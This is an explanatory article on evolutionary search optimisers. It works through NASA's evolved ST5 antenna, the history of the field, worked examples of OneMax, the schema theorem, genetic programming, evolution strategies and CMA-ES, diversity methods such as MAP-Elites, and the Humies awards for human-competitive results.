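# Evolutionary search: optimisers that can outperform people without understanding the problem

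## What is an evolutionary search optimiser?

An optimiser is any procedure that looks for the settings that make some measured quantity as high or as low as possible. Evolutionary search, one of many kinds of optimiser, is a family of computer methods that look for good solutions by repeated trial and selection. A program starts with a set of candidate solutions, often random ones, and scores each. It discards most of the poor ones, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies, then repeats the process. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the best candidates are usually far better than any in the first set. Computer scientists also call the field evolutionary computation, and a program of this kind an evolutionary algorithm.

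An evolutionary search optimiser requires less to get started than most engineering methods. A person has to supply a way of writing candidates down and a way of scoring them. Beyond that, Eiben and Smith write in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, the algorithm makes no explicit assumptions about the problem. They list uses as varied as light-trapping structures for solar cells, drug molecules, and the control of container cranes.

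### The loop, with one antenna as the example

In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, each about half a metre across, on a mission called Space Technology 5 (ST5). Linden, Hornby and colleagues, a team from NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere, used evolutionary search to design an antenna for them. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. It had to reach a minimum gain (the strength of its signal in a given direction) at every angle between 40° and 80° from its axis. Its voltage standing wave ratio, which measures how much power is reflected where the cable joins the antenna, had to stay under 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency. Simulation software can check whether a bent wire meets these requirements. Designing a wire shape that meets them is harder, and takes a specialist a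 good deal of time by hand.

The team first chose a way to describe antennas. Each description was a small branching set of commands to add a wire of a given length or turn by a given angle about one of three axes. A computer follows the commands in order and produces one arm of an antenna. Three copies of that arm, each a quarter turn from the last, complete it. The set of commands is the *genotype*, the encoded description that the program copies and alters. The resulting antenna is the *phenotype*, the working object that the program scores.

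Next came the *fitness function*, the rule that gives each candidate its score. For the first ST5 antenna the team multiplied three numbers together:

F = VSWR × gain error × gain outliers

The first factor comes from the standing wave ratio, the second measures how far the gain differs from its target at points 5° apart, and the third counts the points where gain falls below the acceptable minimum. A low F is good. The engineers designed the first factor to penalise an antenna heavily if its ratio missed the requirement, lightly if the ratio was between the requirement and 1.1, and not at all once it reached 1.1, so that the search would gain nothing by lowering the ratio further.

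The *evaluator* is the program, simulator or physical test that works out the score. For antennas, it is a simulator of electromagnetic fields. The fitness function and the evaluator are easy to confuse, but either can be wrong when the other is right. The simulator might get the physics wrong, or the fitness function might reward the wrong thing.

With these parts in place the loop itself is short. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, give a general version that runs roughly as follows:

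1. Create a *population*, the set of candidates that the program holds at one time.
2. Score every member.
3. Make offspring by varying members of the population.
4. Score the offspring.
5. Select which candidates go forward, favouring the better scores, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out or a candidate is good enough.

Many versions also use the scores to choose which members become parents. The variation in step 3 takes two main forms. *Mutation* alters a single parent at random, for instance by lengthening one wire in the antenna by a few millimetres or changing one angle. *Crossover*, or recombination, mixes two parents, such as by joining the first commands of one arm to the last commands of another. In the classical methods both are blind, meaning that the program doesn't estimate whether a change will help before making it. Many offspring are worse than their parents, and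 selection removes them.

Selection uses only the candidates' scores. Eiben and Smith point out that selection operators do not depend on how the programmer has encoded the candidates, and that the choice of mutation and crossover depends only on the type of data in the genotype. A programmer can therefore use the same code for antennas and timetables by writing a new fitness function and a new translation from genotype to phenotype for each.

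The search can be pictured as a *fitness landscape*, a plain on which every possible genotype has a place, similar genotypes are neighbours, and the height of the ground is fitness. The population is a scatter of points that moves uphill as selection keeps the higher ones. (The ST5 team minimised its score, so its good antennas lay in valleys and its population moved downhill.) This movement depends on neighbours having roughly similar heights, which Eiben and Smith call the heredity principle. If slight changes to a genotype changed its score at random, better parents would be no more likely to produce better offspring. The landscape may also have many hills, and a population that has gathered on a low one can stay there. Nobody sees the whole landscape, because the program has heights only for the points it has tried.

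### A short history

The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing proposed a form of genetic search in 1948, in a paper that wasn't published until the late 1960s, and several people wrote evolutionary programs during the 1950s. Few scientists outside the field noticed for almost three decades. Bäck and colleagues attribute this mostly to the limited power of computers at the time and partly to weaknesses in the early methods.

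The lines of research that lasted began in the 1960s, in separate places and with different aims. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, at the Technical University of Berlin, wanted to improve engineering designs by experiment. Their *evolution strategy* described a design as a list of real numbers, changed every number by a small random amount, and kept the new design if it was no worse than the old. At first they rolled dice to choose the changes. They soon found that the size of the random step mattered a great deal and had to adjust automatically during the run. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization* (Bäck, Kononova and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's later development from that discovery. Its best-known descendant, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), uses its recent successful steps to set the directions it samples next.

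Lawrence Fogel, in the United States, wanted to create artificial intelligence. The candidates in his *evolutionary programming* were finite state machines, abstract devices that read a symbol, change internal state and output another symbol. Fogel scored a machine by how well each output predicted the next input, and mutated it by adding or deleting a state or redirecting a transition. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, meant his *genetic algorithms* as a general model of how systems adapt, but other people then used them overwhelmingly for optimisation. Holland worked with populations of bit strings, relied on crossover and gave mutation only a minor role.

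These groups worked in near isolation until the early 1990s. By then John Koza was promoting another branch, *genetic programming*, whose candidates are themselves computer programs. Koza wrote them as trees of expressions, so that crossover could cut a part from one tree and attach it to another. The ST5 antenna is an example of this approach, since its genotype was a tree of commands that built a design. During the 1990s the branches merged into one field, and Eiben and Smith treat them all as versions of a single template. The old names are still used, mostly to indicate what sort of candidate an optimiser works on.

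In the newest branch of evolutionary search, researchers since 2023 have replaced random mutation with large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write program code. In FunSearch, an early system of this kind, the language model receives a selection of high-scoring programs and writes a new one, which an evaluator then scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes FunSearch as a genetic approach with multiple populations of programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method in 2025. The field has grown quickly since then, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a catalogue of more than 180 papers on language models that discover algorithms. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), one of the latest systems, the model also runs its own experiments between the formal scorings. These systems still use a population, an evaluator and selection,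 but it is hard to call their variation blind.

### The search, the product and the user

When people say that a computer designed an antenna, they may mean several different things, and many arguments about evolutionary search go wrong by confusing them. The *search* is the procedure, a loop that runs on a computer until somebody stops it. The *product* is what the search returns, in this case a piece of bent wire. The *user* is the person or organisation that started the search in order to get something.

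A change of plan on the ST5 mission shows the difference between the search, the antenna it produced and the engineers who ran it. While the first evolved antenna was going through its flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, and the antenna now also had to work at angles within 40° of its axis. Only the engineers knew this. They also knew that four identical arms leave a dead spot directly overhead, so they switched to a single arm. They ruled out branching wires, because branches had proved difficult to make accurately. Since the satellite would be spinning about forty times a minute, they added a term to the fitness function that rewarded an even signal all the way round. Then they reran the search. They had a new antenna designed and built as a prototype within a month, and it flew on 22 March 2006. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

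So the users supplied the purpose and much of the knowledge. The search can fairly be credited with the particular lengths and angles, which no one on the team had worked out and which made this antenna meet its requirements.

Some products of an evolutionary search respond to what is happening around them. Eiben and Smith describe a project that evolved control strategies for container cranes and used a physical crane to score them. The evaluator scores a controller's behaviour, so for robots Eiben and Smith add behaviour between phenotype and fitness in the chain that starts with the genotype. A product might in principle react, plan or pursue something even though the loop that made it does none of these. Conversely, a very powerful search can return an inert object, such as a wire. Anyone making a claim about goals or intelligence therefore has to specify whether it is about the search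 or its product.

The user may also understand a product in ways that played no part in the search. Eiben and Smith report that Schmidt and Lipson evolved equations to fit motion-tracking data from oscillators and pendulums, and that some of the equations expressed laws of conservation. A physicist would recognise such a law and know what else followed from it, while the program had only produced an expression that scored well.

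### Optimising without understanding or agency

*Understanding* here means having a model of a problem that supports explanation, prediction under changed conditions, and transfer to new cases. Philosophers disagree about whether this definition is too strict or too loose, but it is clear enough to apply. The ST5 engineers could explain why the four-armed antenna was weak overhead, predict that it would fail in the new orbit, and apply what they had learned to the next design. The evolutionary loop had only a list of genotypes and their scores. The simulator contained a model of electromagnetism, but people had written it, and selection received only the score from it.

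CMA-ES is harder to classify. It keeps a running statistical summary of the directions in which recent steps improved fitness, and one could reasonably call that a model. But it describes the nearby slope of the fitness landscape and explains nothing about antennas. It would look much the same whether the numbers stood for wires or wages.

An *agent*, again as a working term, is a system that chooses actions based on their expected effects on the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal causal definition. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions had different consequences. If someone changes the physics in the simulator and runs an evolutionary search again, it produces a different antenna, so in a loose sense the search has adapted. But it does this by making changes and then measuring which ones score well. The working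 definition mentions expected effects because the classical loop never forms an expectation about what a change will do and acts on it. Someone who prefers the looser reading could call the loop a marginal sort of agent without disputing any facts about the antenna.

The essay *Selection vs Control* quotes a definition from the literature on machine-learning safety, under which a system is an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Evolutionary search meets this definition, which doesn't require a system to explain the objective or foresee anything. It works by running many trials and keeping any improvements. Linden and colleagues describe their method as automated cut-and-try engineering, which goes through millions of potential designs, whereas an engineer would consider far fewer and choose each one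 intelligently. Both approaches can produce a good antenna. Nearly all of the automated attempts are wasted, but this is tolerable when each takes only a moment of computer time.

Evolutionary search also doesn't guarantee the best solution. Eiben and Smith prefer to call evolutionary algorithms "approximizers", since the user may have no way of telling whether a good result is the best one possible. The search also improves designs only according to their score. The first ST5 fitness function left out angles within 40° of the axis, so a longer run with that function would not have pushed the designs to suit the lower orbit.

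## How can blind variation and selection solve a problem?

A search over antennas involves too much physics to follow on paper, but a search on a much smaller problem follows the same steps. Each candidate is a string of eight bits (0s and 1s), and its fitness is the number of 1s it contains. The best string is obviously 11111111, but the program doesn't use that fact.

### One generation by hand

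Suppose the program starts with these four random strings:

| String | Bits | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 01100100 | 3 |
| B | 11010010 | 4 |
| C | 00101000 | 2 |
| D | 10010111 | 5 |

Their average fitness is 3.5. The program can now pick four parents by *tournament selection*. It draws two strings at random, makes the higher-scoring one a parent, and repeats until it has four. Suppose the draws are A against B, C against D, A against C, and B against D. The winners are B, D, A and D. String D is selected twice, C is not selected, and the parents' average fitness is 4.25.

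The program pairs the parents in that order, B with D and then A with D. In *one-point crossover*, it cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps their tails. Finally, it mutates the offspring by flipping each bit with probability 1/8, an average of one flip per string.

| Parents | Cut | After crossover | Bits that flip | Offspring | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | after bit 4 | 11010111 | 3rd | 11110111 | 7 |
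| B and D | after bit 4 | 10010010 | none | 10010010 | 3 |
| A and D | after bit 3 | 01110111 | 8th | 01110110 | 5 |
| A and D | after bit 3 | 10000100 | 2nd and 6th | 11000000 | 2 |

The new average is 4.25, up from 3.5, and the best string now scores 7 instead of 5. All of the rise in the average came from selection. Crossover only moves ones between strings, so the total across the four strings stayed at 17. Mutation happened to add two ones and remove two, though on average it would have removed a quarter of a one more than it added, because the strings held slightly more ones than zeros. But crossover and mutation widened the range of scores from 3–5 among the parents to 2–7 among the offspring, so the next round of selection has a much better string to copy.

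However, none of the four offspring has a 1 in the fifth place, because only C had one there and C lost both of its tournaments. Crossover cannot produce 11111111 until a mutation restores the missing 1.

### Why accumulation beats guessing

Researchers call this problem OneMax and understand it better than any other test problem for evolutionary algorithms. To calculate how long an algorithm takes to solve it, they usually reduce the algorithm to a single parent. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) studies a version that begins with one random string of n bits. In every round, the program copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

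With 100 bits there are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer guessing a billion random strings per second would need around forty trillion years, on average, to find the right one, whereas the single-parent algorithm needs about a thousand trials.

The argument for this is short, and Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, set it out in full. Suppose k bits are still wrong. One way for a mutation to improve the string is to flip exactly one of the wrong bits and leave the other n − 1 bits alone. For any particular wrong bit the chance of this is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), and there are k wrong bits, so

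chance of improving ≥ (k/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ k/(en)

where e is about 2.718. The last step holds because (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) never falls below 1/e. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the algorithm spends at most en/k trials, on average, with k bits wrong. It never accepts a worse string, so it goes through each value of k at most once. Adding up the waiting times for k = 1 to n gives

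expected trials ≤ en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≤ en(ln n + 1)

For n = 100 the main term, en ln n, is about 1,250, which is a little too high because a random string starts with about half its bits right and a mutation sometimes corrects two at once. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the more exact formula en ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln n + 0.5978, which comes to about 1,070. Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer published the first two terms in 1999 with an incomplete proof, and Hwang and colleagues gave a rigorous proof fifteen years later. Their limiting distribution implies that single runs at n = 100 typically differ from the average by a few hundred trials.

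The chance of guessing all 100 bits correctly at once is one half multiplied together 100 times. The accumulating search keeps the bits it already has right while it looks for the next one, so its total time is only the sum of the waits between improvements. With 50 bits wrong, an improvement takes about five trials or fewer. The last wrong bit takes about 270, because nearly every mutation either misses it or spoils another bit, and the last ten bits take up most of the run.

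This works only if partial success raises the score. If fitness were 1 for the complete string and 0 for everything else, the algorithm would do no better than guessing at random.

The single-parent algorithm treats zeros and ones alike, so it would take about a thousand trials on average to find any hidden pattern of 100 bits, just as it does to find a row of ones, provided the score counts the bits that match. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) points out that a program which simply outputs the all-ones string needs only one trial. But that program has the answer built in and would fail on every other pattern.

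A larger population doesn't reduce the total number of trials much on this problem. According to *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011), every algorithm that uses only mutation, at rate 1/n, needs at least en ln n − en ln ln n − 3en trials. This bound is useful only for long strings, since at n = 100 it is about 21 trials.

### The schema theorem and its critics

The OneMax calculation leaves out crossover, which John Holland thought was the main source of a genetic algorithm's power. His explanation, from the 1970s, uses *schemata*. A schema H is a template such as 1\*\*1\*\*\*\*, where an asterisk stands for either value. Its order, o(H), is the number of fixed places, here 2. Its defining length, δ(H), is the distance from the first fixed place to the last, here 3. Every 8-bit string matches 256 different schemata, so scoring one string also gives a little evidence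 about all 256.

The schema theorem applies to a genetic algorithm that picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Let m(H, t) be the number of strings in generation t that match schema H, f(H) their average fitness, and f̄ the average fitness of the whole population. Let L be the length of a string, c the probability of crossover and u the probability that a given bit mutates. Then

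expected m(H, t+1) ≥ m(H, t) × f(H)/f̄ × [1 − c·δ(H)/(L − 1) − u·o(H)]

The ratio f(H)/f̄ represents the effect of selection, which gives a schema more than its share of copies if its strings score above average. The bracket accounts for the chance that crossover or mutation breaks the schema. Crossover can do this only if the cut falls between the schema's fixed places, and mutation only if it flips one of them. The result is an inequality because it ignores offspring that match the schema when their parents did not.

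In the starting population above, B and D match both 1\*\*\*\*\*\*\* and 1\*\*1\*\*\*\*. Their average fitness is 4.5, against 3.5 for the population. If crossover always happens and u is 1/8, the theorem guarantees an expected 2.25 copies of the first schema in the next generation but only 0.83 of the second. The second is easier to disrupt because it has more fixed places that can change and a gap between them where crossover can cut. Short, low-order schemata with above-average fitness therefore have the best guarantee. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) calls these *building blocks*, and describes the building-block hypothesis as the claim that good genetic algorithms combine them to form better solutions.

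The main criticism of the schema theorem is that it holds whether or not genetic algorithms work, so it cannot explain why they do. Many researchers had for years taken it as the explanation. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, concludes that it has "no implications for how well a GA is performing". If a programmer gives every string a random score, schemata that happen to look good in the first generation will still multiply, as the theorem requires, but the new strings that crossover builds from them will be no better than random ones. To conclude that the search improves because good schemata multiply, one must also assume that fit parents tend to have fit offspring. The theorem doesn't include this assumption, which is about the problem and the encoding.

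Altenberg makes the assumption explicit with a result from evolutionary theory, Price's theorem. For the simplest case, write f for a parent's fitness and φ for the average fitness of the offspring it would have. If the program picks parents in proportion to fitness, then

expected fitness of the offspring = φ̄ + Cov(f, φ)/f̄

The first term, φ̄, is the average that variation would produce without selection. The second is the contribution of selection, which depends on the covariance between the fitness of parents and their offspring. For the four strings above, with mutation only, φ̄ is about 3.63 and the second term adds about 0.27. With random scores, the covariance is zero on average, so selection contributes nothing on average. This explains better than the schema theorem how a blind process can make progress, but someone still has to check whether the covariance exists for each problem.

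The building-block hypothesis is still disputed. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) argues that neither the schema theorem nor Holland's other analyses fully support his claim that simple genetic algorithms assemble building blocks efficiently. It also argues that the field accepted the idea partly because it was attractive and Holland endorsed it. *An Overview of Schema Theory* replies that the hypothesis is vague enough for some interpretations of it to be true, and that the controversy has led to some unjust criticism of schema theory as a whole.

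Crossover helps on some problems. Hwang and colleagues cite a function on which an algorithm with crossover finishes in polynomial time, while the single-parent algorithm needs exponential time. A more natural example they give is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. An evolutionary algorithm with crossover needs at most on the order of n³ log n steps for this problem, compared with n⁴ for mutation alone.

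### Swapping parts of programs

One-point crossover works on strings because the fifth bit means the same thing in both parents. Computer programs don't line up like this, so cutting two of them at the same character and joining the pieces usually produces a program that won't run. Genetic programming therefore stores its candidates as trees. The expression (x × x) + 3, for example, has a plus sign at the root and two branches, one with the number 3 and the other with a multiplication sign that has two x's below it. Any branch, together with everything below it, is a complete expression, so crossover can swap a randomly chosen branch from each parent and both offspring are still valid programs.

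Suppose the aim is to find a formula that gives 0, 0, 4 and 18 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. A formula's score is the sum of its squared errors, so lower is better.

| Program | Formula | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | (x × x) + 3 | 70 |
| Parent 2 | (x − 1) × (x + 2) | 68 |
| Offspring 1 | (x + 2) + 3 | 170 |
| Offspring 2 | (x − 1) × (x × x) | 0 |

The program has swapped the branch (x × x) in the first parent with (x + 2) in the second. One offspring is much worse than either parent, and the other is exactly right. The example is contrived, and in a real run far more offspring are like the worse one.

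Mutation in genetic programming usually replaces a branch with a random new one. When two parents swap branches, the branches can differ in size, so offspring can be larger or smaller than their parents. Programmers normally limit the depth of the trees to stop them from growing indefinitely. They also have to choose operations that can accept any value a branch returns. Division, for instance, needs a rule for dividing by zero. The same method works for trees that build objects. With the ST5 antenna, a swap could move a whole section of bent wire from one design to another.

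### Estimating a slope from random samples

When the candidates are lists of real numbers, the program can use their scores to work out how to change the numbers, as well as to choose which candidates to keep. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used an evolution strategy at OpenAI to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. The candidate is a vector θ containing all the network's parameters, and F(θ) is the network's score in a trial. In each generation, the program makes many copies of θ and adds a different random vector σε to each. Every entry of ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. The program then uses the copies' scores to work out which way to move θ.

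The quantity it tries to raise is the expected score of a disturbed copy, J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], where E stands for the average over all possible ε. If x = θ + σε is the disturbed vector, x has a bell-shaped probability density p(x) centred on θ, in proportion to exp(−‖x − θ‖²/2σ²). So

J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

Moving θ moves the bell and leaves F(x) as it was. To find the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest, one therefore has to differentiate only p, and for the normal distribution that is easy:

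∇p(x) = p(x) × (x − θ)/σ² = p(x) × ε/σ

because x − θ is just σε. If this goes back into the integral, the result is

∇J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) × ε]/σ

So the program can multiply each random disturbance by the resulting score, average the products, divide by σ, and take a step in that direction. It doesn't need a formula for F, and F may have jumps or flat places where it has no slope. This calculation estimates the slope of a blurred version of the landscape, in which the height at each point is an average over its surroundings.

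An example with one parameter shows that the method works. Let F(x) = −(x − 3)², which has its peak at x = 3, and take θ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Suppose the program draws ε = 1 and ε = −1. The scores are F(1.5) = −2.25 and F(0.5) = −6.25. Multiplying each score by its ε gives −2.25 and +6.25. Their average is 2, and dividing by σ gives an estimated slope of 4, which matches the true slope at x = 1. Because the estimate is positive, θ moves right, towards the peak. Other draws would give higher or lower estimates, and only the average over many draws is right. Salimans and colleagues always tested disturbances in opposite pairs, as in this example, because this reduces the noise in the estimate.

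Each disturbance is as blind as a mutation in the 8-bit example. The program finds the direction by comparing many disturbances, then discards all the copies and keeps only the shifted θ. The method also divides well among computers, because computers with the same random seeds can reconstruct each other's disturbances and have to exchange only the scores. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

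Their first attempts on some of the Atari games failed for a reason Altenberg would recognise. Random changes to the parameters often produced networks that took the same action whatever was on the screen, so the scores gave little information about which changes were good. The team kept the same search procedure but changed the encoding, adding a form of normalisation that made the networks more sensitive to small differences in the image, so that variation had useful effects.

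### How CMA-ES adapts the shape of its samples

Salimans and colleagues kept σ fixed and disturbed every parameter by the same typical amount. This can be wasteful, for example on a long, narrow ridge that runs diagonally across the landscape. Samples from a round cloud mostly fall off the sides unless the cloud is very small, and a very small cloud moves slowly along the ridge. CMA-ES stretches and turns the cloud to fit the landscape as it searches. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes its state as a centre m, an overall step size σ, and a *covariance matrix* C, a table of numbers that sets the cloud's shape and tilt. Each generation has four steps.

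First it draws a number of new candidates from the cloud:

x = m + σ × (a random vector from the normal distribution with covariance C)

It scores them, ranks them, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones, with the largest weight on the top-ranked:

new m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wᵣxᵣ

Here x₁ is the best candidate, r is the number that it keeps (commonly about half), and the weights sum to 1.

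The program then updates the shape of the cloud. For each of those candidates, let yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/σ be the step from the old centre to that candidate. The product yᵢyᵢᵀ is the matrix of a cloud squeezed flat onto the line through yᵢ, so adding a little of it to C stretches the cloud in that direction. In one of Hansen's illustrations, the cloud starts out round, with a variance of 1 in all directions, and the successful step is (−0.59, −2.2). The program keeps 83 per cent of the old matrix and adds 17 per cent of yyᵀ. The variance along the line of the step rises to about 1.71 and the variance at right angles to it falls to 0.83, which makes a similar step more likely in the next generation.

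A stretch along a line makes no distinction between forwards and backwards, since yyᵀ is the same for y and −y. CMA-ES recovers some of this information with an *evolution path*, p, a fading record of the centre's recent movements:

new p = (1 − d)p + √(d(2 − d)M) × (new m − m)/σ

where d sets how fast the record fades and M = 1/(w₁² + … + wᵣ²) corrects for the averaging of several candidates. Steps in a consistent direction add up to a long path, while steps back and forth cancel. In the basic version, which *EvoGrad* (2025) sets out in a single line, the full update of the shape is

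new C = (1 − a − b)C + a·ppᵀ + b(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + wᵣyᵣyᵣᵀ)

with a and b as two small learning rates. Hansen suggests that a should be about 2/n² and b about M/n² for a problem with n parameters. They have to be small because C contains a lot of numbers. With ten parameters it has 55 independent entries, far too many to estimate from a generation of nine or ten samples, so the program builds up its picture over many generations.

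The last step is to set σ. CMA-ES keeps a second path, q, similar to the first but rescaled so that length means the same in every direction. It compares the length of q with K, the average length the path would have if selection were random:

new σ = σ × exp(s(‖q‖/K − 1))

where s is another small constant. A path longer than K means that successive steps keep pointing the same way, so fewer and larger steps would cover the same distance, and σ goes up. A shorter path means that the steps are undoing each other, probably because the centre is hopping back and forth over a peak, and σ goes down.

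In Hansen's interpretation, C comes to approximate the contours of the landscape. On a smooth bowl-shaped function, the best C should match the inverse of the matrix that describes the bowl's curvature, up to a constant. For the search, this would turn a long, tilted valley into a round bowl, which can cut the number of trials on badly stretched problems by orders of magnitude. Hansen says the evidence for the match is strong but a rigorous proof is missing. CMA-ES also uses only the ranking of the candidates, so replacing every score with its cube, for example, would not change its behaviour. It can still end up on a local peak. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) presents a framework for modern variants of the method.

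### Keeping candidates that are different

The 8-bit population lost its only 1 in the fifth place when selection discarded the string with the lowest score. Any population can suffer this kind of loss, because a candidate with a poor score may hold a part that the final solution needs. Small changes to that candidate may also lead eventually to a higher score than the current best candidates can reach. Selection also makes the members of a population more alike, and once they are nearly identical, crossover has nothing to mix. Several methods therefore keep some candidates because they differ from the rest.

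*Novelty search* is the most radical of them because it does not select for performance. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that the user defines a way to measure the distance between two behaviours, and the algorithm tries to produce as many different behaviours as possible. It commonly scores a candidate by its average distance from the most similar behaviours seen so far. The user still checks performance, but only to decide when to stop.

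If a maze has a dead end right next to the exit, a search that selects robots for closeness to the exit will fill up with robots that drive into the dead end, because reaching the exit requires first moving away from it. In a novelty search, another robot that ends up in the dead end soon scores low because many others have already done so, while a robot that reaches a new corridor scores high. Mouret and Clune report that novelty search can beat performance-driven search on deceptive problems like this one, but works less well when the space of possible behaviours is very large. A very large space contains too many behaviours that are new but not useful.

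Mouret and Clune's own method, *MAP-Elites*, keeps both variety and quality. The user chooses a performance measure and also a few features of interest. For robot designs the performance might be speed and the features height and weight. The program divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, one of them for tall and light robots, another for tall and heavy ones, and so on. Then it

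1. creates a number of random designs, measures the performance and features of each, and puts each in its cell, keeping only the best where several land in the same one;
2. picks an occupied cell at random and makes a varied copy of the design in it;
3. measures the copy's performance and features to find which cell it belongs to;
4. stores the copy if that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, and otherwise throws it away;
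5. returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A design competes only with others in its cell, so a slow, heavy robot survives unless the search finds a faster one of the same height and weight. Its offspring may land in a different cell and replace the design there. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which letting offspring move between cells produced better designs in each cell than running a separate search for each. They also report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall design than algorithms that look only for the single best one, though they call their experiments preliminary. The user gets a map of the designs, which shows, for instance, how much speed a robot loses as it gets heavier. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such design can exist or because the search never found one.

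A map with one cell for strings that have a 1 in the fifth place and another for strings that don't would have kept string C, at least until a better string appeared in the same cell. But MAP-Elites preserves variety only along the dimensions the user specifies, so the user would have had to choose that feature in advance. MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, aimed to reduce that number, starting from the idea that the best designs in different cells are likely to have much in common. If so, their genotypes occupy only a small part of the genotype space, even when their behaviour differs widely, and a search can concentrate on that part.

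The *island model* doesn't require the programmer to choose features. The programmer splits the population into several smaller ones, runs the usual loop separately on each, and occasionally copies a few candidates from one island to another. Chance alone makes the islands diverge, so they are likely to lose different traits. Suppose a second island in the 8-bit example still has strings with a 1 in the fifth position, and one of them, 00101111, which scores 5, is copied to the first island. If the program crosses it with the first island's best string, 11110111, and cuts both after the fourth bit, one of the offspring is 11111111.

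The programmer has to judge how often to allow migration. If candidates move between islands constantly, the islands become one big population again, and the first fairly good candidate can take over everywhere. Without any migration, the islands are separate runs, each with a smaller population than a single run could have had with the same computing power.

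## Where has evolutionary search outperformed people, and by what measure?

OneMax has a known answer, so solving it quickly doesn't show that evolutionary search can do an engineer's job. John Koza, the main promoter of genetic programming, wanted to judge the method by comparing its results with people's. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) calls a result *human-competitive* if it meets any one of eight criteria. For example, a result qualifies if somebody has already patented the same invention, if it is at least as good as a result that counted as an achievement when it was discovered, or if it holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs that people wrote.

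A result can be human-competitive without being better than what people can already do. Koza lists 76 results, which vary a good deal. One is a 1996 rule for a row of simple cells to determine whether more of them started as 0s or 1s. It beat every rule people had written for the problem. Another is a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition.

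The Humies, an annual competition, has given prizes for human-competitive results since 2004. Researchers enter their own published work and state which criteria it meets. In the first year, the five judges, including Koza, accepted six of the eleven entries. The prizes total US$10,000 in 2026, according to the Humies' *Call For Entries*.

In 2026 the organisers replaced the original eight criteria with four stricter ones, listed in Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*. A result must now be a patentable new invention, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as a new scientific result, improve on the most recent human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem, or win a regulated competition. Reinventing something from an old patent no longer counts, nor does finishing in the middle of a competition's rankings. But a new scientific result need not outperform anything, and neither set of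 criteria takes account of the resources the search used or whether a simpler search would have done as well.

The gold awards since 2023 have gone to faster code for cryptography (2023), readable programs that pick out structures in biomedical images (2024), a method for combining human experts' solutions (2025), and short programs that calculate exponentials and other functions (2026). Language models wrote the variations in some recent entries, including a silver winner in 2025, but variation was blind in every case below.

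The 2025 winner's search began with work that experts had already done, and the criteria don't account for how much people contribute. Koza's measure for this was the A/I ratio (artificial to intelligence). *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2000) already used the term. The ratio divides what the automatic method delivers by the intelligence that people supply when they apply it to a problem. A chess program full of rules written by grandmasters might play brilliantly and still have a low ratio. Neither quantity has a unit, so nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, but a rough estimate is still worthwhile.

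### An antenna with a human rival

The ST5 antenna had a direct competitor. The mission had hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design its antennas, and engineers there produced a quadrifilar helix, made of four wires wound in a spiral. The NASA team worked on its antenna separately at the same time.

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two versions of the search. One used the trees of commands already described, with a population of 200. It simulated each antenna several times with small random errors in the wires and joints and kept the worst score, so that a design that worked only if built perfectly would score badly. The other version represented the arm as twelve numbers, the coordinates of the ends of four wire segments. Its fitness function squared each shortfall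 in gain below a target and added up the results. This version had a population of 50, replaced half of it in each generation, and ran for at most 100 generations, so a run tested about 2,500 designs.

The team described the margin differently over time. In the abstract of their 2004 Humies entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden called the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Elsewhere in the entry, they argued that theirs deserved an award because it met the mission's requirements and the contractor's did not. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote that the evolved antennas had "outperformed" the hand-designed one.

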